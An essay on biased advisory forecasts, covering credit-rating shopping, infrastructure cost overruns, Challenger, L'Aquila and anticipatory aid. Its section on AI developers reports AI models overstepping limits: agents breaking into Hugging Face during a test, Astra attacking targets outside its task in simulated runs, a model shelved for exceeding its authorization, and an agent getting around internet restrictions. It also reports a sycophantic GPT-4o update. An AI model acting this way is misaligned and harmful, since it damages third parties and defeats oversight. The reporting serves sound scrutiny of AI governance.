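Even when officials gain nothing from either decision, they can lose more from one kind of mistake. Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 10% chance of committing a crime, and jails another 100 with the same risk. A newspaper can name each of the roughly ten released defendants who offend, but nobody can identify the roughly 90 jailed defendants who would not have offended.

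In their model, Imai and colleagues assume that a crime may look worse if the judge released the defendant than if the judge demanded bail, even if the harm is identical. In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations to release made judges more lenient. A plausible reason is that judges fear blame, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and following a recommendation gives them some protection when a case goes wrong.

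Fear of blame can't fully explain judges' decisions, since New York's judges released nearly half of the riskiest defendants and the judge in Dane County was more lenient than the guideline. Still, calibrated forecasts could make hidden mistakes easier to see. A court could add up the forecasts to estimate and publish how many people it had jailed unnecessarily, such as the 90 here, even though it can't identify them.

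### Why governments leave forecasts unused

Probabilities about wars, epidemics or the economy often never reach the officials making the decisions, whereas a bail judge who receives a score has it in front of her when she decides. Hardly any research has tracked what happens to these forecasts inside governments, so the evidence is mostly testimony from people whose careers depend on forecasting.

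A former senior adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs a forecasting centre, has written that officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and that forecasters spend weeks wording questions the officials never asked. A senior official or the minister's private office is likely to send back a paper containing a bare percentage as too technical. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph. In his experience, small gains in accuracy make no difference to a decision, and numbers help most when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. He adds that Britain closed its internal forecasting market and that American intelligence ended one too.

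An analyst who advises decision makers about the future gives a different explanation, which is that someone has already decided what matters before a forecaster receives a question, and that this step is often more important than the forecast. The analyst repeats a remark attributed to Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, that some of the most useful material during the pandemic explained what was going on rather than forecasting. It helped people see what they could do and what would probably follow.

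Both accounts are believable, and they fit the earlier finding that weather customers often wanted advice more than probabilities. But the writers have something to gain. The former adviser offers training in the reasoning he recommends and complains that funders chose to pay for forecasting platforms and research instead.

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute has answered such criticism by saying that most of the institute's influence is confidential, and that it has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities and advised senior American national security officials. The head also admits having hoped for far better results. In the same reply, the head says that the most useful forecasts for decision makers are often conditional ones, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, and expects AI to make these far cheaper to produce. According to the reply, officials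 particularly want to add confidential documents to the evidence, which a public forecasting platform can't allow.

This too is testimony, and it comes from someone defending the institute's funding. Outsiders can't check the confidential examples. The clearest public example is a forecasting tournament that helped inspire a large philanthropic funder to pay for better tests of AI systems. The funder's announcement cites the tournament, so the forecasts evidently reached a decision-maker, though at a foundation rather than a government.

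## Records and cases in which the user gained from going ahead

Judges and hotline workers who receive risk scores earn nothing by releasing a defendant or opening an investigation, but a bank that has put together a bond issue earns its fee only if investors buy the bonds. Investors' decisions depend largely on forecasts of how likely the debt is to default. Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch make these forecasts and publish them as letter grades, starting with AAA for the safest debt. The issuer, which is the bank or company selling the debt, usually chooses the agencies and pays them.

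### Shopping for a credit rating

Before the financial crisis of 2008, an issuer could show a planned deal to several agencies, learn what rating each was likely to give, and pay only for the ratings it wanted to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites a president of Moody's who admitted that investors didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal but not been hired to rate it. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one especially doubtful deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

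The economists Skreta and Veldkamp asked why this became a problem only in the 2000s, when issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argue that the debt had become more complex. Suppose a simple bond has a 3% risk of default, and two honest agencies each overestimate or underestimate it by 0.1 points, with equal probability. An issuer that publishes only the lower estimate shows investors an average risk of 2.95%. If the bond is so complex that the agencies err by 2 points, the average published risk falls to 2%. An issuer can therefore gain from shopping for ratings when agencies disagree, even if they are all honest.

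In the model by Bolton and colleagues, the agencies may be dishonest too. An agency that gives a good rating to a bad investment earns a fee now but risks its reputation later. Some investors allow for this conflict of interest, but others take the rating at face value. Inflating ratings is most profitable in a boom, when more investors are trusting and few defaults expose the agency. For a broad range of assumptions, two agencies serve investors worse than one because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating, even though two ratings could give investors more information.

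Most of the evidence comes from the complex debt at the centre of the crisis. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages or other debts and sell claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so the bank could sell most of the pool as AAA, provided that not too many of the debts defaulted together. A deal whose pool consisted of bonds or tranches from other deals was called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO).

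If issuers shop for ratings and agencies are honest, tranches with only one rating should do worse than the rest, since the other agencies presumably offered a lower grade. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) tested this on about 30,000 tranches. After allowing for the type of debt and the year of issue, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. For tranches that began as AAA, the difference was 13.8 points. Before these adjustments, tranches with one rating had the lowest downgrade rate, at 13%, compared with 16% for those with two and 22% for those with three. Riskier kinds of debt may have needed more ratings to sell, which would explain the difference.

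So some issuers probably did shop for ratings, but this can't explain most of the collapse, since only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating and 86% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz think faulty models caused much of the damage. The agencies underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time, and repeated the mistake across thousands of similar deals. For years, S&P's model for corporate debt assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. This may also have helped issuers who shopped, since it made S&P the agency to visit for a lenient rating.

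### When the agency bends

An issuer with two AAA ratings may not have needed to hide a third opinion, because agencies that fear losing the business can raise their own ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) call this practice catering in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* and worked out how to tell it from shopping.

| | If issuers shop among honest agencies | If agencies cater to issuers |
|---|---|---|
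| Deals with two top ratings | Do better than deals with one | Do no better |
| An agency's adjustments to the output of its own model | Have nothing to do with its rival's assumptions | Are larger when the rival is more lenient |
| Deals with large upward adjustments | Suffer no more downgrades than others | Suffer earlier and larger downgrades |

The results mostly supported catering. Among 2,790 CDOs, AAA deals rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of them. The odds of a formal default event were between about an eighth and two-fifths as high for single-rated deals as for dual-rated ones, depending on the controls. Griffin and colleagues also found that, across 716 deals, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by an average of 30%, and their estimates of how far defaults would coincide differed by 57%. Yet across the wider market, the agencies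 agreed on the AAA rating for 96% of the money in dual-rated tranches.

Moody's and S&P often reached that agreement by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a deal to be AAA than S&P's did, S&P typically went 7% above its model's figure. In the opposite case, Moody's typically went 3.5% above its own. The adjusted deals suffered more downgrades, though they should have done well if the agencies had good reasons for the adjustments, such as a skilled manager whom the model couldn't take into account. This evidence is more convincing than the comparison of deals with one rating and deals with two, because single-rated deals made up only 11% of the sample and may have been unusual in other ways.

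Griffin and colleagues estimate that a second rating raised the price investors paid for an average deal's AAA debt by about $1.5 million, and the rating cost the issuer about $500,000.

Benmelech and Dlugosz reached a different result partly because they looked at the securities inside CDOs, with data ending in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs themselves and followed them until June 2010. Shopping and catering may also both have been common, in different parts of the market. In *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2016) found signs of shopping in mortgage securities rated below AAA, where those with a single rating lost more. Investors seem to have partly noticed, since they had demanded higher yields on the securities that later did badly. At the AAA level, 93% of the securities had two or three ratings,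 and those ratings agreed 97% of the time, which looks more like catering. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested whether agencies favoured the large issuers that brought them the most business, and found that securities from large issuers fell further in price than similar ones from small issuers.

Some of the ratings were better than their reputation. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that by 2013, AAA-rated American mortgage securities without government backing had lost an average of 2.3%. That is far more than AAA debt should lose, but not a general collapse, and the AAA securities built on the riskiest mortgages did particularly well. They accept that the ratings of CDOs were much worse, which fits the theory that ratings fail most where the debt is hardest to assess.

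The remedy for a biased advisory forecast depends on whether the bias comes from shopping or catering. If the agencies are honest, requiring issuers to disclose every rating they request is enough, because investors can then take into account the ratings that issuers would otherwise have hidden. Disclosure does not help if the agency raises its forecast before giving it. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend that issuers pay up front, whatever the rating, and disclose every rating. They admit that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work carefully, so someone would also have to inspect its methods.

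### Roads, railways and the projects nobody built

Railway promoters are in much the same position as bond issuers. They supply the cost estimate, want the government to approve the project, and seldom pay for the overrun. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and the average overrun across all projects was 28%.

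They concluded that error couldn't explain the overruns. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, and estimators should learn from them, but the overruns were no smaller at the end of the century than 70 years earlier. Their preferred explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying." They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners and engineers said they had adjusted forecasts to satisfy their superiors. In a later overview for the World Bank, Flyvbjerg (2005) gives optimism a larger role alongside misrepresentation and calls for better incentives as well as better methods.

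Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that overruns can appear even if every estimate is honest and unbiased, because governments choose projects partly by their estimates. This is the optimizer's curse applied to public works. Suppose a government is considering 300 roads that would each cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $90 million. Honest engineers estimate $80 million for a third of the roads, $100 million for another third and $120 million for the rest. The government approves any road with an estimated cost below its benefits, so it builds the 100 roads estimated at $80 million. All of them overrun by 25%, although the average estimate for the 300 roads was right.

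This answers the claim that honest mistakes must go in both directions, since the engineers' mistakes did until the government made its choice. It also explains why overruns persist even as engineers gain experience. Engineers who are right on average have no bias to correct, and the overruns will continue as long as their estimates are noisy and affect the choice.

Selection alone may not explain why nine projects out of ten overrun. Suppose that the errors follow normal distributions and that errors in the cost estimates account for a quarter of the variance in how good the projects look. If the government builds the better-looking half, about 67% of its projects will overrun. If it builds only the best-looking tenth, about 84% will. Selection could explain a large part of the record, but it would have to be very strict, or the estimates very noisy, to explain all of it.

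The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to look at the projects governments turned down. In the example, the rejected roads have an average estimate of $110 million, which is too high. If promoters had instead taken $20 million off every estimate, the average for all 300 roads would be $80 million, which selection could not produce. Nobody learns what an unbuilt road would have cost, but independent engineers could price a random sample of all the proposals, including the rejected ones.

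Earlier drafts of the estimates would also help. If a team's internal estimate was $100 million and the ministry received $80 million, someone should have to explain the change, just as S&P should have had to explain its adjustments. Projects that a government must build at any price, such as the replacement for a condemned bridge, could provide a test for simple optimism. Selection and lying should have little effect on their estimates, so if these projects overrun as often as others, the engineers are probably just too optimistic.

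Records like these are rare. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) studies the accuracy of cost estimates in Sweden's national investment plans from 2004 to 2022, a much more complete record than a collection of well-known projects. But a road has to look reasonably good to enter a national plan, so even this sample is somewhat selected.

The remedy also depends on the cause of the overruns. If the cause is selection, the ministry can add a standard percentage to every estimate before it decides, and the overruns should disappear on average. But if promoters are lying, they will learn about the percentage and lower their estimates further to offset it.

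### The night before the Challenger launch

Large records can show that forecasts were too favourable, but they can't show what people said to one another when the forecast was bad. The best source for that is the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the disaster to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings failed to seal in the cold.

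The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that this could happen. Overnight temperatures would be below freezing, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues explained in a teleconference that cold rubber would seal too slowly. The company advised NASA not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had got past a seal.

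NASA's booster managers objected strongly. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against it. Another asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. The engineers repeated their warning, and then a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The vice president joined three other managers in approving the launch, without the engineers having a vote.

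At an ordinary flight review, the contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove that it wasn't, and the vice president described the pressure in much the same way. The engineers couldn't prove it because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold, but no one could have proved that the launch was safe either. After only 24 flights, the evidence was so uncertain that the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

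The engineers also presented their evidence badly. The discussion centred on flights with damaged O-rings, and because some of these had taken place in warm weather, temperature didn't seem to matter much. The commission looked at all the flights and found damaged O-rings on only three of the 20 warmer launches, but on all four of the coolest. The participants had left out the undamaged flights, which is the same kind of mistake as judging cost estimates only by the projects that went ahead.

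Nobody in the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch gave a probability. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, later calculated one from the data available that night. They put the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 13% or more at the launch temperature, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. An own-action forecast should contain a pair of figures like this, one for each option. It would at least have made it easier to answer the objection that O-rings had also been damaged in warm weather, and the managers would have had to defend accepting a risk of one in eight.

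The decision to launch belonged to Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight. Neither he nor the manager of the shuttle programme heard the warning, because neither knew about the teleconference. The booster managers considered the matter settled at their own level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the decision makers had known all the facts. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice "to accommodate a major customer", which makes this a case of catering as well.

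The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. In his appendix to the report, he wrote that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of a loss by then was about 22% if the engineers were right and 0.025% if the managers were. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

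Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers believed their figure, out of "fantastic faith in the machinery," or gave it to reassure the politicians who funded NASA. The dispute over public works has the same difficulty, because a forecast that people gain from repeating looks the same whether or not they believe it. Feynman did notice that managers kept up their confidence by treating the shuttle's return from flights with O-ring damage as evidence that such damage was acceptable.

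### AI developers and their own models

Companies that develop advanced AI also assess products they want to launch, and in most cases they run the tests themselves. Revenue from a new model goes mostly to the company, while much of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on other people, so the company's private threshold for risk is probably well above the social one.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, then decides whether to release the model, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's rules of the same year gave the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with oversight from the board. In both companies, the advice is meant to reach the person with the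 final say, which is an improvement on NASA's arrangements in 1986. But either company can still release a model over its advisers' objections.

Companies using these frameworks mostly assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. They don't have to estimate the probability of serious harm with and without a release. The chief executive therefore receives something closer to a recommendation than an advisory forecast, and outsiders have no stated probability to check afterwards.

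The company also interprets the results. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true because the threshold is demanding, but the company that decided whether the model had crossed it also wanted to sell the model.

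Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, its rivals will take its place and the world will be no safer. The argument against it is that companies are under the most pressure to take risks when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. S&P was in a similar position when it matched Moody's more lenient assumptions. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise allowed it to relax its requirements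 if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 show how such advice works under pressure. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of its framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began to release the model.

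The warning therefore changed how OpenAI released Astra, and to whom, but did not stop the release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. This may have been a reasonable decision, because with good safeguards a dangerous ability need not lead to much harm. Outsiders learned more about the risk on 28 September, from tests that Britain's AI Security Institute had run before the release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had switched off OpenAI's protective filters, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do the same. But people deciding whether to use Astra could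 have benefited from them 25 days earlier.

On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. This is the clearest recent case of internal advice stopping a release when stopping was expensive. A day later, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. However, another incident like the one in July would also have been expensive for a company raising money, so OpenAI's private interest may have favoured caution too.

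Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He offered the delay as evidence that the industry didn't need to slow down. It is some evidence that companies can restrain themselves, but it comes from an executive who was arguing against outside restraint.

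In a smaller case from 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the behaviour of an updated version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and users who had tried the new version liked it. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later wrote that the release had been the wrong call. Managers did not need to hide anything to go ahead, since they had several kinds of evidence and gave more weight to the favourable kinds.

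OpenAI could correct that mistake because the model ran on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, can't take them back. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo harm already done, and some harm comes before release. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, so a review only before the launch would have come too late to prevent it. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most training and testing in which its most capable models used tools.

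Outsiders see about as much of this record as investors once saw of credit ratings. They get reports on released models and occasional news about unreleased ones. To judge whether a company holds back the right models, they would need the dated assessments of every model it considered releasing, including models it retested after a bad result.

Someone working inside the company could collect such a record. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

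Hiding information from embedded evaluators would be much harder than hiding it from an agency that sees only the documents an issuer sends. But the history of credit ratings suggests asking who pays the evaluators and who can replace them. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whose contract ends after an unwelcome report, has the same reasons to be lenient as Moody's and S&P had. If evaluators have no access to the board, their warning could stop with a middle manager, as Boisjoly's did.

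## Systems that fix the response before the forecast arrives

Engineers and managers had not agreed on how cold was too cold to launch Challenger, so they had to argue about it the night before the launch. Officials in the Italian city of L'Aquila had a similar problem in the spring of 2009. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for about three months, and there was no rule for how much danger would justify a warning.

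### What the people of L'Aquila heard

The tremors had already led some schools to evacuate. A local laboratory technician, Gioacchino Giuliani, was predicting larger earthquakes from radon measurements. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, but the media reported them and some people left their towns.

The government's Civil Protection Department sent its expert panel, the Major Risks Commission, to meet in L'Aquila on 31 March. In a wiretapped call before the meeting, the head of the department told a local official that it would be "more of a media operation" to reassure the public (Jordan 2013, *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*).

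The experts concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small earthquakes as a sure sign of a large one. This was correct, but it didn't tell residents whether a large earthquake had become more likely, which they needed to know. The tremors had raised the probability, and Jordan, an American seismologist, thinks they raised it by perhaps as much as 100 times, although it was still very low. At a press conference before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had wrongly said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were discharging energy.

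Late on 5 April, after another strong tremor, Vincenzo Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as people in the region often do. He remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay in. The large earthquake came at 3:32 in the morning and killed 309 people, including his wife and daughter.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, accusing them of giving the public incomplete and contradictory information. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, though the accusation wasn't that the seven had failed to predict one. In October 2012, a court sentenced each of them to six years in prison. According to Physics World, the judge thought their "conscious and uncritical" part in the media operation made them more guilty.

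Two years later, an appeal court cleared the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended (Mackinnon, 2014). The appeal judges found that only his words had a proven link to what some of the victims did (The Scientist, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*). Italy's highest court upheld both the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015 (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

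Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L'AQUILA* reports that a civil appeal court found that seven students who died in the earthquake had behaved incautiously, and that the government was not liable for their deaths. Users who are left to decide can therefore be blamed for the outcome, even after an official has told them there is no decision to make.

### Why separation and thresholds go together

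After the earthquake, the Italian government appointed an international commission of ten scientists, chaired by Jordan. The commission published its advice in October 2009 and a full report two years later. Jordan's main lesson was that scientific advisers should give objective information about hazards, and that civil authorities should weigh the benefits of protection against the costs of false alarms and missed earthquakes. In L'Aquila, the authorities had instead responded to Giuliani's predictions by taking up the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake was coming. The commission recommended probabilities as the best way to keep the roles of advisers and authorities separate.

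However, L'Aquila's officials could not have decided what to do from probabilities alone. The chance of a large earthquake is typically below 1% a day even during a series of tremors, and at such low probabilities any rule for raising an alarm will cause many false alarms or miss many earthquakes. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) therefore also recommended that authorities set probability thresholds in advance for actions of different sizes.

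Suppose, to use invented figures, that the normal chance of a destructive earthquake in a given week is 1 in 50,000, and that tremors raise it to 1 in 500. Evacuating the whole city would be unnecessary 499 times out of 500. But the city could inspect its school exits for almost nothing, and it could open heated halls for people in the weakest stone houses. If it had already set thresholds of 1 in 5,000 for the inspections, 1 in 1,000 for the halls and 1 in 20 for an evacuation, it would now inspect the exits and open the halls but not evacuate, and nobody would have to declare the city safe or unsafe.

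Setting thresholds and separating forecasting from decision-making protect each other. Without thresholds, officials who receive a figure of 1 in 500 during a crisis can call it negligible or alarming, depending on what they want to do. If officials dislike what a threshold requires, they can ask the scientists to lower the estimate unless the two roles are separate. The commission also wanted an independent panel to interpret the forecasts, constant testing of the models against new earthquakes, and for the authorities to publish forecasts in quiet periods. If people can see the figure every week, they will notice a sudden change in how officials calculate or describe it.

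The commission (Jordan and colleagues) wrote that no formal approach existed for converting earthquake probabilities into actions, and that short-term forecasts had not been convincingly shown to add much to long-term ones. Strict building codes remained the best protection. Italy's official 2004 hazard map had already put L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones.

### How forecast-triggered aid works

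Humanitarian agencies have gone much further with thresholds. They traditionally raise money after a disaster, when the need is obvious but it is too late to move livestock or buy food before prices rise. Under anticipatory action, an agency agrees beforehand which forecast will trigger a response, what the response will be and how it will be funded.

The largest funder is the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). Each of its plans includes a trigger, a list of actions, money reserved for them and a study of what happened (CERF, 2025). By November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries.

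Planners first choose the kind of disaster. CERF's plans cover severe shocks that occur only about once every three to five years, because regular budgets should cover ordinary seasonal needs. The planners then look at old forecasts, or run today's forecasting model on old weather data, to see how often each possible trigger would have worked. They also choose how early to act. Thompson and Gibbins explain in *Managing basis risks effectively* (2026) that earlier triggers leave more time for useful actions but rely on less certain forecasts. For some hazards, the forecast becomes reliable only when it is too late to act.

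Next, the agencies agree on who will do what, and the funder reserves the money. The agencies often need some of it immediately to store supplies and train people. A Red Cross plan for droughts in Zimbabwe had 182,440 Swiss francs for preparation and another 366,878 for release when the trigger was met, according to The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe Drought Early Action Protocol Summary* (2023).

After that, activation can be very quick. On 24 October 2025, CERF activated its plan for Cuba within four minutes of the forecast for Hurricane Melissa reaching the threshold, releasing $4 million five days before landfall. Haiti's plan had released another $4 million on 21 October. Jamaica had no such plan and received $4 million from CERF only after Melissa had struck it at the highest hurricane category, although CERF's analysts had warned on 23 October that the storm would be historic for Jamaica.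 Their warning still allowed the fund to pay several days sooner than it otherwise could have.

Sometimes the agencies act and the disaster doesn't come. Thompson and Gibbins argue that people should stop treating this as a failure, since one in four responses to a reliable 75% forecast should turn out to be unnecessary. Agencies and donors find this hard to accept, and several of the practitioners Thompson and Gibbins consulted had struggled to explain such cases. Repeated false alarms can also reduce people's trust, as in the road-salting experiments.

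### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A river district has a severe flood in 20 of every 100 seasons. An agency can spend $1 million on aid each time, and the aid does twice as much good before a flood as after it. If the agency doesn't act before a flood, it sends the same aid afterwards. Planners test a strict trigger and a loose one on past forecasts. In the last column, one unit is the good done by $1 million of aid sent after a flood.

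| Rule | Floods with early aid | Actions in vain | Floods with late aid | Total spent | Good done per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the flood | 0 | 0 | 20 | $20 million | 1.00 |
| Strict trigger | 14 | 6 | 6 | $26 million | 1.31 |
| Loose trigger | 18 | 22 | 2 | $42 million | 0.90 |

The strict trigger catches 14 of the 20 floods, a hit rate of 70%, and gives a false alarm in 6 of the 80 other seasons, or 7.5%. It is clearly better than waiting. The loose trigger catches four more floods but is worse than waiting because it leads to 16 more actions in vain.

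This calculation assumes that aid does no good if the flood doesn't come. That would be roughly true of an evacuation, but poor families can still use cash. If aid without a flood does half as much good as aid after a flood, the strict trigger's figure rises to 1.42 and the loose trigger's to 1.17, and both are now better than waiting. The choice of action can therefore matter as much as the quality of the forecast.

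The strict trigger pays out in one season in five, so the agency's $1 million would sit unused in most seasons. A fund that backs 25 districts like this one can expect an average of five activations a season. If the districts' risks are independent, $10 million would cover every claim in more than 99% of seasons, even though the fund has promised $25 million. But disasters tend to cluster, and a single storm can activate several plans, as Melissa did when it triggered two of CERF's in four days. A real fund therefore needs a larger reserve.

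### Does early aid help people?

In July 2020, CERF released $5.2 million before floods in Bangladesh. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, Pople and colleagues (2021) compared families who had each received about $53 with similar families who had received nothing. The recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions and borrowed at lower cost.

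This is good evidence that the money helped, but it can't show how much the timing helped, because the other families didn't receive the same amount later. Balana and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of timing in a randomised experiment in northeast Nigeria. Families who received cash before a flood took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than families who received it afterwards.

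More recent reports contain much less about outcomes. CERF's update of November 2025 reports $147 million paid out since 2020 and 6.1 million people reached, a total that includes planned figures for projects still under way. It also cites an estimate by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that each dollar brings "up to sevenfold returns", which is the best case and gives little indication of the average. In July 2026, Thompson and Gibbins drew on interviews with six practitioners and survey answers from 28. They found that agencies do not routinely check how well their forecasts predict the condition that sets off the response. Many have to choose a forecast because it is available and comes from a respected provider.

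The Bangladesh study and the Nigerian experiment support early aid, but neither compared a fixed trigger with a committee that had the same forecast and the same money. The case for fixing the trigger rests more on speed and consistency. Decisions made case by case can also get aid out early. In May 2025, CERF released money in South Sudan before the season's floods, based on a forecast and without one of its formal plans.

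### The discretion that remains

People still make many decisions when a trigger is fixed, but they make most of them before the forecast arrives. They choose the hazard, which forecast to use, the threshold and the districts. For CERF's plans, UN agencies usually make these choices with national governments, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approves the money, typically for two years at first.

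These people can have interests too. CERF's commitments have grown from about $48 million in 2020 to about $125 million, while its yearly income has fallen from $624 million to a projected $410 million. A fund in this position has a reason to prefer strict triggers that rarely pay out, and a government that expects to receive the money has a reason to prefer loose ones. One practitioner told Thompson and Gibbins about adjusting thresholds until they produced the desired number of activations. That may be a sensible way to correct a model with a known bias, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from setting the threshold to fit the budget.

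Some practitioners wanted a way to stop an activation if the forecast improved after the threshold had been crossed. This would save money in a drought that develops over months. But an agency that can cancel whenever the forecast improves will cancel some responses it should have completed, so the conditions for stopping need to be fixed in advance, just as those for starting are.

The hardest case is when people on the ground can see that the trigger is wrong. Malawi had a severe drought in 2016, but its policy with the insurer African Risk Capacity did not pay out because the insurer's model had wrong information about which crops farmers had planted. The insurer later corrected the model and paid about $8 million, long after the harvest had failed. An official with the authority to act on the visible drought would have released money sooner.

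Some funds keep a committee for this reason. The Start Fund, run by a network of aid charities, lets a rotating group of members decide whether to release money. It has acted on expected disease outbreaks and refugee movements, for which nobody has a reliable forecasting model. Thompson and Gibbins note that such committees can be slower, less consistent and prone to group biases. Funds that use them also can't easily buy insurance, because an insurer wants to know exactly what it is promising to pay for.

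A sensible compromise would let local people start a response that the trigger has missed, using a smaller sum and giving a written reason, but not cancel one that it has set off. This would waste some money, but nobody could use local knowledge as an excuse for ignoring a warning.

Fixed triggers also make a single measurement very valuable. Mexico had sold a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a hurricane is strong enough. Mexico received nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced payment after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, unofficial readings by a hobbyist who chases hurricanes strongly influenced the official estimate of the storm's strength. Nobody has suggested that he was dishonest, but an investor or a government could send someone to take readings and report only the favourable ones. A forecaster at the American hurricane centre said he had deliberately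 not looked at the terms of such bonds, so that he could judge the weather without knowing who would gain. He had to arrange for himself the separation that Jordan recommended.

A payment that rises gradually with the storm's strength would help, because a small change in the estimate would then change the payment only slightly.

### An AI that predicts and a gate that closes

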